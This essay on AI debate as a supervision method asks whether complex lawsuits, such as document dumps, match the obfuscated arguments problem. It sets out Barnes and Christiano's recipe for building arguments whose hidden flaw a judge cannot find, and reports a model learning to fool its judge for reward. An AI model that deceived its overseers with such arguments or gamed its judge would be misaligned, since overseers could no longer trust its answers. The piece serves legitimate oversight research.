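# Is complex litigation an example of the obfuscated arguments problem in AI debate?

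## AI debate, lawsuits and why people compare them

AI debate is a method of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a less capable judge decides who wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train systems whose work people cannot check directly. Developers commonly train AI on human feedback, where a person rates an answer and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This fails when the person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, as with a ten-thousand-line program or a paper in an unfamiliar field. A second AI system of similar ability might still find the faults. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which one superhuman system scrutinises another, a human rules on their exchange, and the ruling becomes the reward in training.

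### How a debate narrows to one claim

In the 2018 proposal, two debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Because one side's win is the other's loss, each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test by experiment in each setting.

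The debaters follow one disputed claim at a time instead of going through every argument for and against. Suppose a coding assistant has changed a shop's payment software, and the question is whether the new version can ever charge a customer twice. Alice, who defends the change, says it cannot, because the program retries a payment only when the payment library reports a timeout, and a timeout means that no money moved. Bob accepts the first claim but disputes the second. Alice replies that the library's charge function reports a timeout only if the bank never received the request. Bob says the function also reports one when the bank took the payment but answered late. The dispute is now about how a single function behaves. The judge can read its documentation, or run it against a slow test server, without understanding the thousands of lines of code around it.

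Researchers who test AI judges on code ask for similar proof. Under one set of instructions in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge may mark a solution incorrect only if there is a concrete failing input, with the wrong output traced through the code.

Checking a single line of argument can be enough because Bob chooses which one to check. If Alice's conclusion is false but would follow from her reasons, at least one of those reasons must be false, and Bob picks a false one. He does the same with the reasons she gives for that claim, and so on until he reaches a false claim small enough to check. If her conclusion is true and she has supported it only with true claims, any line Bob chooses will end at a true claim.

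Debate can greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers in a very large range. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too. Bob names a wrong half, Alice splits it, and the process repeats. A range of 2<sup>100</sup> numbers, about a 1 followed by thirty zeros, shrinks to a single number after a hundred halvings, and the judge only has to check some sums and test whether that number is prime. More generally, Irving and colleagues proved that, with best play, a judge capable only of quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows moderately with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. The proof assumes that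 the debaters have unlimited computing power. This matters in the prime-counting example because Bob has to know the right count to name the wrong half.

People do not narrow their arguments this way unprompted. In *Writeup*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tried free-form debates about physics puzzles and found that the dishonest debater, who defended a wrong answer, could often avoid giving precise answers and steer the debate away from the weak parts of the case. They then switched to formats that required debaters to choose one claim and spend the next round on it.

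### Soundness and completeness

A debate procedure is sound if a false claim cannot win against a competent opponent, and complete if a competent debater can always defend a true claim successfully. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines both properties more strictly. In its version, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Completeness means that when the claim is correct, Alice can win by breaking it down honestly and correctly, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that when the claim is incorrect, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by honestly following the procedure, whatever Alice does.

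Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A judge who rejects every claim has a sound procedure, and one who accepts every claim has a complete procedure, but neither procedure is useful. Achieving both properties is hard when the debaters have limited computing power, because of the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater may be able to support a false conclusion with a long argument whose flawed step neither side can find.

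Experiments with much shorter exchanges moderately support debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology before human judges who were not experts in them. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance.

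Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went further and used debate to train a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against its solutions, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The critic needed a word limit because, in early trials without one, it won on almost every problem by writing at length. Carro and colleagues limited each debater to three turns of about 100 words, and Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words, so neither result is much evidence about arguments that run to hundreds of steps.

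### A lawsuit in the same terms

Suppose the shop's customers really did pay twice, and the shop sues the company that supplied the software. The shop sets out what it believes happened. The supplier admits some points and denies others, which narrows the dispute before trial. In the United States and some other countries, the next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions. The shop can ask for old versions of the code, bug reports and the engineers' messages. Each side may also hire an expert, here probably a software engineer, to examine the code and explain it to the court.

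If the case reaches trial, the judge decides questions of law, and either the judge or a jury decides the facts. Whoever decides the facts will usually know less about payment software than either expert, and less about the events than either party. The judge in AI debate is in the same position, which is why Irving and colleagues called legal argument a useful analogy. They thought that knowing when legal arguments lead to the truth, and when they don't, would help in designing debates between AI systems.

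A court also has to reach a decision, so when the evidence leaves a question unsettled, the burden of proof determines which side loses. In most civil suits, the party bringing the claim must show that the claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If the jury cannot tell whether the supplier's change or the shop's own server caused the double charges, the shop, as the claimant, loses even if it was right. In debate terms, the court gives up some completeness to protect its soundness. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) treats burden-of-proof rules as a cornerstone of procedural justice, which an AI system would bypass if it decided a case on weak evidence without applying them correctly.

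Irving and colleagues pointed out two of the comparison's limits. First, lawyers argue for whoever hires them, so the supplier's lawyer cannot agree with the shop. AI debaters may choose their answers, and both may choose the same one. The hope is that training will lead both to tell the truth. (Experimenters often assign one debater the wrong answer anyway, to see whether the honest debater wins.) Second, the rules for winning differ. In the 2018 proposal, a debater wins by showing one flaw in an opponent's argument, because this lets a short debate stand in for a long one. Lawsuits often depend on several pieces of weak evidence, and a shop with five indications that the software was at fault may lose one of them and still deserve to win. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters could state their confidence in each point. A weak point would then be open to attack only if the debater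 had overstated their confidence in it, but Irving and colleagues wanted experiments before trusting the idea.

The two sides of a lawsuit can also start with different information. The supplier wrote the software and holds the bug reports, which the shop can't see until discovery. In their debate experiments, Carro and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues each used the same underlying model for both sides. Such debaters can still lack access to each other's private reasoning, but neither starts with a store of documents that the other has never seen.

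### The comparison with evidence law

In a July 2020 post, Cullen O'Keefe, then at OpenAI, compared AI debate with evidence law, the rules about what a court may hear. He chose courts because the stakes are high, a human decides the facts, and the rules are designed to find the truth, more so than in a parliament or an election campaign. American federal courts admit relevant evidence by default, and to be relevant, evidence need only make some fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Most of evidence law consists of exceptions to this default, many of which exist because jurors make mistakes. Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury, confusing the issues or wasting time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Other rules restrict the use of a person's character to prove how that person acted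 on a particular occasion.

O'Keefe thought designers could learn from this long experience which kinds of argument to watch for. They might also restrict debate by training the debaters to avoid certain arguments or by having a mediator remove those arguments before the judge reads anything.

His worry about misleading arguments has since gained some experimental support. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to a small criminal trial, in which two AI debaters accused different suspects from a detective story with a known solution. In some debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, padding, logical fallacies or repeated early impressions. Across 369 human judges, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, which accused the real culprit in half of those debates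 and an innocent person in the rest. The researchers used only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may well have a smaller effect.

Rohin Shah, who summarised O'Keefe's post for the Alignment Newsletter, found the idea sensible and expected some lessons to generalise. But he replied that evidence law is specialised to arguments about guilt or innocence and may not carry over to the questions people want AI debate to answer. His description of evidence law is slightly too narrow, since the same federal rules govern civil suits like the shop's. Still, civil trials are also mostly about past events in human affairs, while a judge of AI debate may have to rule on a proof or a research plan.

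A reader of the post raised a different objection, that rules of evidence may have evolved to serve the legal system, whose aims are wider than truth, and that the people who wrote them may have been wrong about what misleads a jury. O'Keefe answered that truth is the main aim of evidence law. He allowed for exceptions such as the privilege that keeps a client's talks with a lawyer confidential, but noted that courts read such privileges narrowly because they keep the truth out. He argued that the legal system's other aims mostly work through other rules, such as time limits on bringing a claim, which serve finality, and the high standard of proof in criminal trials, which reflects a preference for punishing too little over punishing too much. This is a fair defence of evidence law, but it helps less with litigation as a whole, because deadlines and standards of proof are among the tools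 that a designer of AI debate might most want to borrow.

### Why it matters whether the problems match

Evidence law deals mainly with the weaknesses of whoever decides the facts. The obfuscated arguments problem would remain even with a careful and unbiased judge, because it arises when the honest debater, who defends the correct answer, cannot point to a flaw in the opponent's argument. The question is therefore about lawsuits more generally. When a court cannot handle a complex case, is it facing the same problem that makes AI debate fail?

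The shop's suit could fail in several ways that look alike to an observer. The decisive bug report may have been among four million pages, and the shop's lawyers never reached it. They may have found it, but the jury could not follow the engineer who explained it. Or both sides' engineers may have had all the code and all the time the court allowed, and still nobody could find the faulty step. Better searching might solve the first problem and a clearer expert might solve the second, but neither would help with the third.

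A designer who treated all three as the same failure could easily copy the wrong remedy. For example, rules for handing over documents do little to help when both debaters have already read everything. A debate with such rules might look as thorough as a well-run trial, but a dishonest debater could still win with the same arguments and receive the training reward each time.

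## How an obfuscated argument works

The obfuscated arguments problem came out of experiments in which people played the AI systems. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI staged debates about questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little calculation. One asks whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts (it doesn't). An honest and a dishonest debater, who both understood the problem, argued before a judge who did not.

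The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They deliberately set a strict target because they wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, and a small average improvement in accuracy would not have been enough. According to *Writeup*, free-form debates did not work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

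The researchers spent the following year closing loopholes. Judges recruited online often paid too little attention, so to find careful readers who did not know physics, the researchers accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. They also let debaters question an earlier copy of their opponent about what a statement had meant. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* a dishonest tactic that none of these changes stopped. A debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

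Barnes had already encountered the problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. As the honest debater, she knew that without friction both jets must reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe and that its water would therefore go further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault.

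The honest debater might still have won by explaining the perpetual motion argument, which is short and persuasive. But the judge would then have had to weigh one whole argument against another, instead of ruling on one small claim.

### The argument trees

To study the tactic, Barnes and Christiano drew arguments as trees. The debated question is at the top, with an honest and a dishonest answer. Below it are smaller questions whose dishonest answers are together meant to imply the dishonest answer above. Each of these questions can have smaller questions of its own. The tree has a flaw if an answer does not follow from the ones beneath it, or if a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest answer to the same question.

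They drew such trees for problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In each case, they saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every question in the tree. The honest debater would have to choose which half to pursue at each early fork, but it was unclear which one contained the mistake. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build a tree like this for every physics question they had been studying.

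The honest trees were unwieldy too. One already had around 30 questions when less than half of it was written out. The largest disagreement at the bottom of that tree was over whether a claim was almost certain or 96% likely, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. Such small doubts can decide a long argument, because if a conclusion needs 30 independent steps and each is 96% likely to be right, there is only a 29% chance that they all are. In another honest tree, Barnes and Christiano thought the honest debater would probably lose if the judge ruled on one particular claim, and would have to go back and rebuild that part of the argument.

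These honest arguments were fragile: an error in one or a few steps could invalidate the whole argument. The judge therefore could not simply distrust long arguments that depend on every step. The judge also could not distrust an argument for differing from the debater's real reasons for believing the answer, because an honest expert often relies on shortcuts and instincts that a layperson would not accept, and has to build a longer argument without them.

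Theorists had pointed out years earlier that debate could fail when the best play requires too much computation. Barnes and Christiano added that people debating in ordinary language could often create this situation while appearing to play honestly.

### A recipe for building one

Barnes and Christiano also gave a general method for constructing obfuscated arguments. A debater starts with an answer to defend, true or false, and picks a related sub-claim. The sub-claim should be likely to be true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. It should also sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough that accepting it when it is false gives real support to a false answer. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends each of those points in the same way.

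Suppose the new version of the payment software can charge a customer twice. Alice and Bob have both seen thousands of similar programs and know that this design goes wrong, but neither has found the fault. Alice, who must defend the software, claims that the part that sends payments is sound, and that if it is sound, no customer can pay twice. The fault is equally likely to be in the sending code or somewhere else, so Bob has to guess which of her two claims to attack. If he attacks the wrong one, Alice spends the next round defending something true. Otherwise, she splits the false claim in two and he has to guess again.

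After many rounds, Alice is either defending a true claim or has collected several false claims that she is allowed to assume, which make the original false claim easy to support. She never needs to know where the fault is. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving about a newer debate procedure, gives a similar example from programming, where someone submits all the code for a task as one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer will struggle to find them, and the programmer probably doesn't know where they are either.

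### Ten splits and one false claim

A version in formal logic makes the odds exact. Suppose Alice has to defend F, which is false. She picks a statement A that is 50% likely to be true and claims both that A is true and that A implies F. "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. So if A is true, only her second claim is false, and if A is false, only her first claim is false. Bob can't tell which claim is false without knowing whether A is true.

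Alice then defends each claim by splitting it again. To support A, she picks another even-odds statement, B. She claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. To support "A implies F", she does the same with a statement C. She is now making four claims, and exactly one is false, whichever of A, B and C are true.

| Whether A is true | What else decides it | The only false claim |
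|---|---|---|
| A is false | B is true | B implies A |
| A is false | B is false | If B implies A, then A is true |
| A is true | C is true | C implies that A implies F |
| A is true | C is false | If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F |

If A, B and C are independent, each row has a one-in-four chance of being the real situation. Alice can keep splitting claims to any depth. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 final claims and exactly one is false, so each is about 99.9% likely to be true. A judge who checks 50 of them at random will find the flaw about 5% of the time. In a debate that follows a single line of argument, the judge sees only one final claim, and Bob will reach the false one by guessing once in 1,024 debates on average.

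Alice only has to write out the ten splits along the line that Bob follows, but Bob would have to examine up to 1,024 claims to be sure of finding the flaw. If his computing power doubles, Alice can cancel the gain with one more split.

This example is artificial because A could be about anything, and a judge would wonder what it had to do with F. The recipe avoids that by requiring sub-claims that are relevant and sound natural. But the debaters may know something about relevant sub-claims, and any knowledge that makes one half look more suspect than the other improves Bob's chances. The weakest point in the case for the recipe is that a dishonest debater may not be able to keep finding relevant sub-claims that the opponent can only guess between.

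*Writeup* describes a counting problem in which something similar happens without any invented statements. The debaters have to count the numbers in a long range that have some property. They know the true total for this range, but otherwise they can count exactly only in short ranges and must estimate in longer ones. Alice overstates the total by 1,000 and spreads the excess evenly, so each half is about 500 too high. If Bob's estimates are too rough to reveal the difference, he has to choose a half at random, and Alice divides the excess again. After ten halvings, only about one error is left in the current range. Each later choice is as likely to lose that error as to keep it, so after twenty halvings the chance that the final range contains any error is about one in a thousand.

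In the earlier example of counting primes, Bob knew the right count for each half, but here he knows only that the total is wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can essentially trust only the conclusions that an honest debater with limited computing power could verify. In complexity theory terms, debate would then cover a class of problems called MA instead of the larger class PSPACE. Problems in MA have a short proof that a checker can verify quickly using random numbers.

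A reader suggested asking both debaters to write out their full arguments in advance, so that each could quote the other's unsupported statements. Barnes agreed this would work and thought it was close to how people would run debates in practice. But it only works when the whole argument is short enough to write down in language the judge understands, and debate was meant to settle much longer arguments.

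### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano's other example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two very large primes. Finding those primes is extremely hard, but quick tests can show whether a number is prime without finding its factors. The debate is over whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater runs one of these tests, which shows that the number is not prime, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater chooses a number X so that a factor seems equally likely on either side of it, then claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it has none at all. The honest debater knows from the test that at least one of the two claims is wrong. But a debater who could reliably tell which claim to attack, round after round, could use that ability to find the factors.

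In June 2024, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* restated the example with many ranges instead of two. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each one is empty. The number has only two prime factors, so at most two of these claims are false. The opponent has to check every range to be sure of finding a false claim. If there were a million ranges and the opponent checked a thousand at random, they would find a false claim at most about 0.2% of the time.

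Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a real debate. The two arguments look different, and an honest debater might convince the judge that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than finding the factors. The opponent's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence that the proof is correct, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor would be only weak evidence that none exists. In a 2021 interview with AI alignment podcast host Daniel Filan, Barnes added that the proof would not be very long. A judge could also learn to reject any argument that depends on an opponent's inability to factor a large number.

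Other cases may be harder to recognize. Barnes and Christiano noted that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years. They thought that in physics, both sides' arguments would look like ordinary physics.

### Why the honest debater's reply is not enough

An honest debater faced with an obfuscated argument can truthfully say that one of its steps must be wrong and that it isn't possible to tell which. But a dishonest debater faced with a long, correct argument can say the same thing. In the RSA example, the dishonest debater can claim that the proof of the primality test contains an error but is too long for anyone to find it.

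The judge sees a complicated argument whether it is honest or obfuscated. One debater says errors are unlikely enough for the judge to trust it, and the other disagrees. Every step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost every step will be correct if it is obfuscated. If one of 1,024 final claims is wrong, a judge who checks 50 will find no error 95% of the time. After finding no error, a judge who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should be about 51% confident that the argument is honest.

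A judge who accepts any argument in which nobody can show a flaw gives up soundness. Rejecting every argument that might contain a hidden flaw gives up completeness instead, because dishonest debaters can then defeat long, correct arguments just by expressing doubt. In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes said she had always seen the problem as one of completeness. The difficulty is rejecting obfuscated arguments without also rejecting honest ones that look the same.

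The honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is suspicious. Barnes called this the obvious next step, but doubted that an expert could always justify the suspicion. In the interview with Filan, she described two debaters who disagree about how to approach a physics problem. One says from experience that analyzing energy is more likely to give the right answer than analyzing forces, and the other claims the opposite experience. To settle this by debate, they might have to review every problem either had ever worked on. An AI system is unlikely to have kept such a record of its training, even if the training left it with a reliable instinct.

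### Four conditions

Barnes and Christiano described the problem by comparing obfuscated arguments with honest arguments that resemble them. In the obfuscated case, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong. The argument is invalid because of a small number of flawed steps, but neither debater knows where they are, and the argument is too large for a simple search to find them. In the honest case, both debaters know that the conclusion is right, but the argument is long and a few errors could invalidate it. Barnes and Christiano also required that the honest debater be unable to convince the judge that the opponent could show a flaw if one existed.

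For use on other disputes, such as lawsuits, these requirements can be arranged as four conditions:

1. Every step of the argument is open to the opponent.
2. The opponent knows that the conclusion is false.
3. Neither side can find the flaw with the resources it has.
4. The judge cannot tell the argument from an honest one.

Barnes and Christiano's post contains these conditions but not this list. The first condition is only implicit there, because both debaters could read the whole argument and were meant to stand in for copies of one AI system. It has to be stated for lawsuits because one side may not have a document that would expose the error.

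The second condition separates obfuscation from shared ignorance. Barnes and Christiano wanted a procedure that would bring out whatever an AI system knows. If neither debater knows the answer, there is nothing to bring out, and a judge who remains uncertain has made no mistake. People commonly know that a conclusion is false without knowing what is wrong with the argument for it when their knowledge comes from another source. Barnes knew from conservation of energy that the pipes argument was wrong. A defendant who was at home on the night of a burglary knows that the prosecution's conclusion is false, even if the flaw is in a statistical analysis that the defendant cannot follow.

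The third condition applies to both sides. If the dishonest debater knows where the flaw is, the problem is concealment, and questioning that debater might expose the flaw. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this case, Irving replied that their work assumes two debaters with similar abilities, and that one should not be able to hide things from the other if the other can inspect its thoughts or the material it was given. He accepted that this would not hold against a much stronger opponent. Human litigants rarely have such access to each other, so it is a more serious possibility in court that only one side knows where the flaw is.

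The words "with the resources it has" also matter, because almost any flaw could be found with unlimited time. Barnes and Christiano therefore called the problem a quantitative limitation. More computing power lets debaters check longer arguments, but the argument for a given conclusion may still be too long for them to check.

The fourth condition concerns what the judge can see. An expert may find an argument odd, but Barnes explained in a reply under the 2020 post that this doesn't help unless the expert can explain the oddity to the judge. The RSA-2048 argument probably fails this condition. An argument would also fail it in any field where the judge knew from past cases that opponents nearly always find an error if one exists.

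### How often the problem would arise

The 2020 work is good evidence that people can run into the problem, but much weaker evidence of how often they would. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what the team had done. They had built a number of these arguments and judged that a practised debater could produce them in general, but had not robustly shown this. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes said nobody had tested this systematically. She also thought AI systems might be better than people at constructing such arguments, in which case the human tests would underestimate the problem.

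Theorists have nevertheless treated the problem as serious. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an obfuscated argument as one against which the opponent can do no better than guess at random. Obfuscation emerged naturally in the human tests, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues took as a sign that debates in some settings are likely to drift towards it (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2025). In October 2026, Li and colleagues still described obfuscation as a major obstacle for earlier attempts to design debate procedures with provable guarantees.

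One of the two broad hopes Barnes set out in her 2025 comment is that obfuscated arguments will rarely cause trouble in practice. They may be hard to construct for most false claims, and she thought it plausible that her own method for constructing them would fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. One reason, which she gave in a 2024 comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, is that a successful obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error thinly over many final claims. This is easy when the claims are about factors of a large number, but in other cases debaters may often be able to tell that it is hard.

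The problem would also be rare if honest debaters could usually find a compact, stable argument, meaning one that survives small errors. Barnes suggested that the honest debaters in 2020 may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence, but she thought exceptions were easy to find. For example, an AI system might learn to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without seeing a translated sentence. It could know what a phrase means from faint patterns across millions of pages, yet have no short argument for a judge who speaks only one of the languages. However, Barnes also suspected that a false translation would soon lead to contradictions, so the dishonest debater might still struggle.

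Later experiments have done little to settle the matter. In a 2025 reply to Barnes, Irving said that experiments since the original work had been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem. Barnes wanted studies that use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and that demand very high reliability instead of a statistically significant improvement over a baseline. Showing a significant improvement takes many debates, which tends to make each one cheap and shallow.

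She also hopes for a procedure that can detect whether the debaters would have found a flaw if there had been one. In the RSA-2048 example, both debaters understand the mathematics behind the primality test well enough to judge quickly whether a proposed step in its proof is correct, but they have no such understanding of which range contains a factor. If a procedure could detect that difference, a judge could trust some long, fragile arguments, because an opponent's failure to find an error would be evidence that they were sound. Newer procedures instead require honest debaters to give stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed one, but Barnes did not think it solved her original examples. Even the procedure she hopes for would not cover things an AI system knows but cannot support with any argument a person could follow.

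## Burying facts in documents and confusing the judge

Lawsuits often become complex because they involve more documents than anyone can comfortably read, or because the evidence is too technical for the judge or jury to follow. In both cases, someone can usually find the flaw in a bad argument.

### How a document dump works

In a document dump, one side hands over a mass of mostly irrelevant material so that the relevant items are hard to find. Suppose the supplier of the shop's payment software has an email in which an engineer warned about double charges. During discovery, the shop asks for everything about payment errors. The supplier can't legally destroy or withhold the email, but it can include the email among millions of pages of server logs, staff rotas and duplicate attachments, which the shop then has to search.

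Real document dumps can be just as crude. Slaw's *Data Dumps* describes a 2010 insurance case in which the plaintiffs admitted that nearly 30% of what they had handed over was irrelevant, including car and camera manuals. A software glitch may have caused part of the problem. The plaintiffs had also mistakenly handed over thousands of confidential emails with their lawyers, and the judge ruled that they could no longer keep these private. Criminal defence lawyers told Slaw's columnists that prosecutors sometimes dump documents too, by opening their whole file to the defence without pointing out the evidence that helps the defendant.

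A party can even try to bury the facts in documents it gives the judge. The lawyer Michelle Yeary describes a 2025 case in Nevada in which the court asked a plaintiff only to list which documents were not confidential and why. The plaintiff attached 5,890 pages of exhibits and left the court to find the answer. The judge threw out everything except a spreadsheet.

Under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party answering a request for documents in an American federal court must either produce them as it keeps them in the usual course of business or organise and label them to match the request, as e-Discovery Team's *Rule 34* explains. The first option is based on the assumption that a working business keeps its records in an order an outsider can follow. In *Venture Corp. v. Barrett* (2014), which eDiscovery Law's *Back to Basics* summarises, the plaintiffs sent about 41,000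 pages in bare folders with no index. The court said it would have expected, at a minimum, to see which employee each document came from.

### Three disputes about dumps

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, produced far more documents when it sued the car-parts maker Collins & Aikman. It accused the company and several people, including the former chief executive David Stockman, of inflating reported income, partly by counting supplier rebates too early. Stockman asked for documents in 54 categories, and 25 of his requests were for the evidence behind particular claims in the SEC's complaint. The SEC sent him 1.7 million records, or 10.6 million pages, in 36 databases, and told him he could search them as well as the SEC could.

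But Judge Scheindlin recounts in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Collins & Aikman Corp* (2009) that the SEC's lawyers had already sorted the useful documents into about 175 folders. They refused to hand over the folders because the selection would reveal their thinking about the case. Scheindlin disagreed. A party must have evidence for the facts it alleges in a complaint, so showing which documents support each allegation reveals little beyond the complaint itself. The SEC could not rely on the "usual course of business" option either, because an investigation is not a routine activity that generates well-ordered files. She ordered the SEC to produce or identify documents organised to match Stockman's requests.

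The SEC had also argued that Stockman could find the same documents by searching. Scheindlin replied that such searches were known to be inaccurate, and cited a study in which keyword searches found only 57% of the known relevant documents. Expert searchers working by hand found 68%.

The law firm Sidley summarises a Nevada case, *Flynn v. Love*, in which the defendants asked Michael Flynn, who was representing himself, for material about expert work in an earlier lawsuit. He and his fellow plaintiffs offered them 30 boxes in a storage shed, without saying where the shed was. Magistrate Judge Carla Baldwin told the plaintiffs to find the documents the defendants had asked for and label them. The plaintiffs then sent documents that were often lumped together, with as many as 2,625 pages in a single file.

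In March 2023, Baldwin gave Flynn 30 days to search his files and say which documents answered which requests, and ordered him to pay the legal fees the defendants had incurred in bringing the matter to court. Baldwin later set those fees at $12,275 for 41.5 hours of work, a little over a third of what the defendants had sought (Baldwin, 2023, *Flynn et al v. Love*). The award covered the cost of complaining about the document dump but not the cost of reading it.

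Both of those productions were plainly disorganised. A court has more difficulty when a party has followed an agreed method and still produces an enormous number of documents. A contractor, Acciona, and a public sewerage district near Vancouver sued each other over a wastewater plant. They agreed on a procedure for selecting documents with software that learns from human reviewers which ones are relevant. The district's software kept learning during the review, while Acciona used an older kind that ranked documents based on a preset sample of human decisions. The district narrowed about 8 million documents to 224,367. Acciona narrowed about 16 million to 3,903,780, but the district found only 1,714,099 unique documents among them.

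The district asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to make Acciona remove the irrelevant and duplicate items, but Justice Bruce Elwood refused in July 2025. Nguyen's *The State of Document Dumping in BC after Acciona* reports that the judge found no benchmark for how many irrelevant documents make a dump. He also warned that insisting on a list with fewer irrelevant documents could cost more than it was worth and push parties to leave out relevant ones. He asked the two sides to work together on further searches instead. Acciona later paid $235 million to settle, as Daily Hive reported, so no trial established whether anything important was buried in the list.

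Judges in British Columbia have been more willing to find that a party dumped documents when the party behaved badly in other ways. Nguyen counts eight other decisions there that dealt with accusations of dumping, and the court confirmed or supported the accusation in six. In one family's dispute, a man listed 33,297 mostly irrelevant documents. The court later considered this alongside evidence that he had interfered with documents and failed to disclose important ones, and drew an inference against him.

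### Reading 1.7 million records

Suppose a reviewer gets through 50 records an hour. The SEC's 1.7 million records would then take 34,000 hours. Fifty reviewers would need 680 hours each, which is 17 weeks of full-time work. At an assumed $60 an hour, the bill would be about $2 million. Scheindlin called a page-by-page review of a collection that large an undue hardship "by any definition". The bill could ruin a small business, though a large company might well pay it.

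A dump of 1.7 million records is easier to deal with than an obfuscated argument with 1,024 final claims, partly because the two grow differently. To double the reading, the sender has to find another 1.7 million records, and the other side can keep up by hiring twice as many reviewers. A dishonest debater can double the opponent's work with one more round of splitting and multiply it by 1,024 with ten more. The SEC would have needed about 1.7 billion records to increase the reading that much.

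The records also contain clues about where to look. An email has a sender, a date and a subject, so the shop can start with emails from the engineers who worked on payment retries in the month before the new version came out. Even the keyword searches in the study Scheindlin cited found more than half of the relevant documents. The obfuscated argument had no such clues, because no claim in it looked more suspect than any other.

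Once the shop's lawyer opens the engineer's email, she will recognise what it is, and the judge will probably understand it when she reads it aloud. A final claim in an obfuscated argument may be just as easy to check, but the honest debater doesn't know which claim to show the judge.

The sender may also already know where the important documents are. The SEC's lawyers had their 175 folders, so an order to organise the documents could work. A dishonest debater who has built an argument by repeated splitting has nothing similar to hand over.

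A typical document dump therefore fails the third of the four conditions, that neither side can find the flaw with the resources it has. It meets the first, that every step is open to the opponent, only formally, because a party that can't afford to read the documents is hardly better off than one that never received them. The second condition may also fail, because the shop may only suspect that its supplier knew about the fault, and not know that the supplier's account is false.

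The case is hardest when the sender has never read its own files and the recipient can't afford to search them. Neither side can then find the email with the resources it has, and a judge may be unable to distinguish the documents from an honest production, as Elwood's remark about benchmarks suggests. The third condition, taken literally, could hold. But the difficulty would still be a shortage of money, which a court can relieve by making the richer party sort the documents or pay for the sorting.

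### AI makes filings cheaper to write

A document dump works because sending documents costs less than reading them. AI has also made legal documents much cheaper to write, and American courts are receiving more of them.

*Pro Se Automation* (2026), by Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, measures the change using records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. People without lawyers accounted for about 11% of the cases for years, but their share reached 16.8% by the 2025 fiscal year. In their first 180 days, these cases generated 158% more docket entries (items in a court's running record of a case) per court than in the period before AI, and they were not ending any sooner. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) lists 27,370 new suits in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025, with another 29,323 by May 2026.

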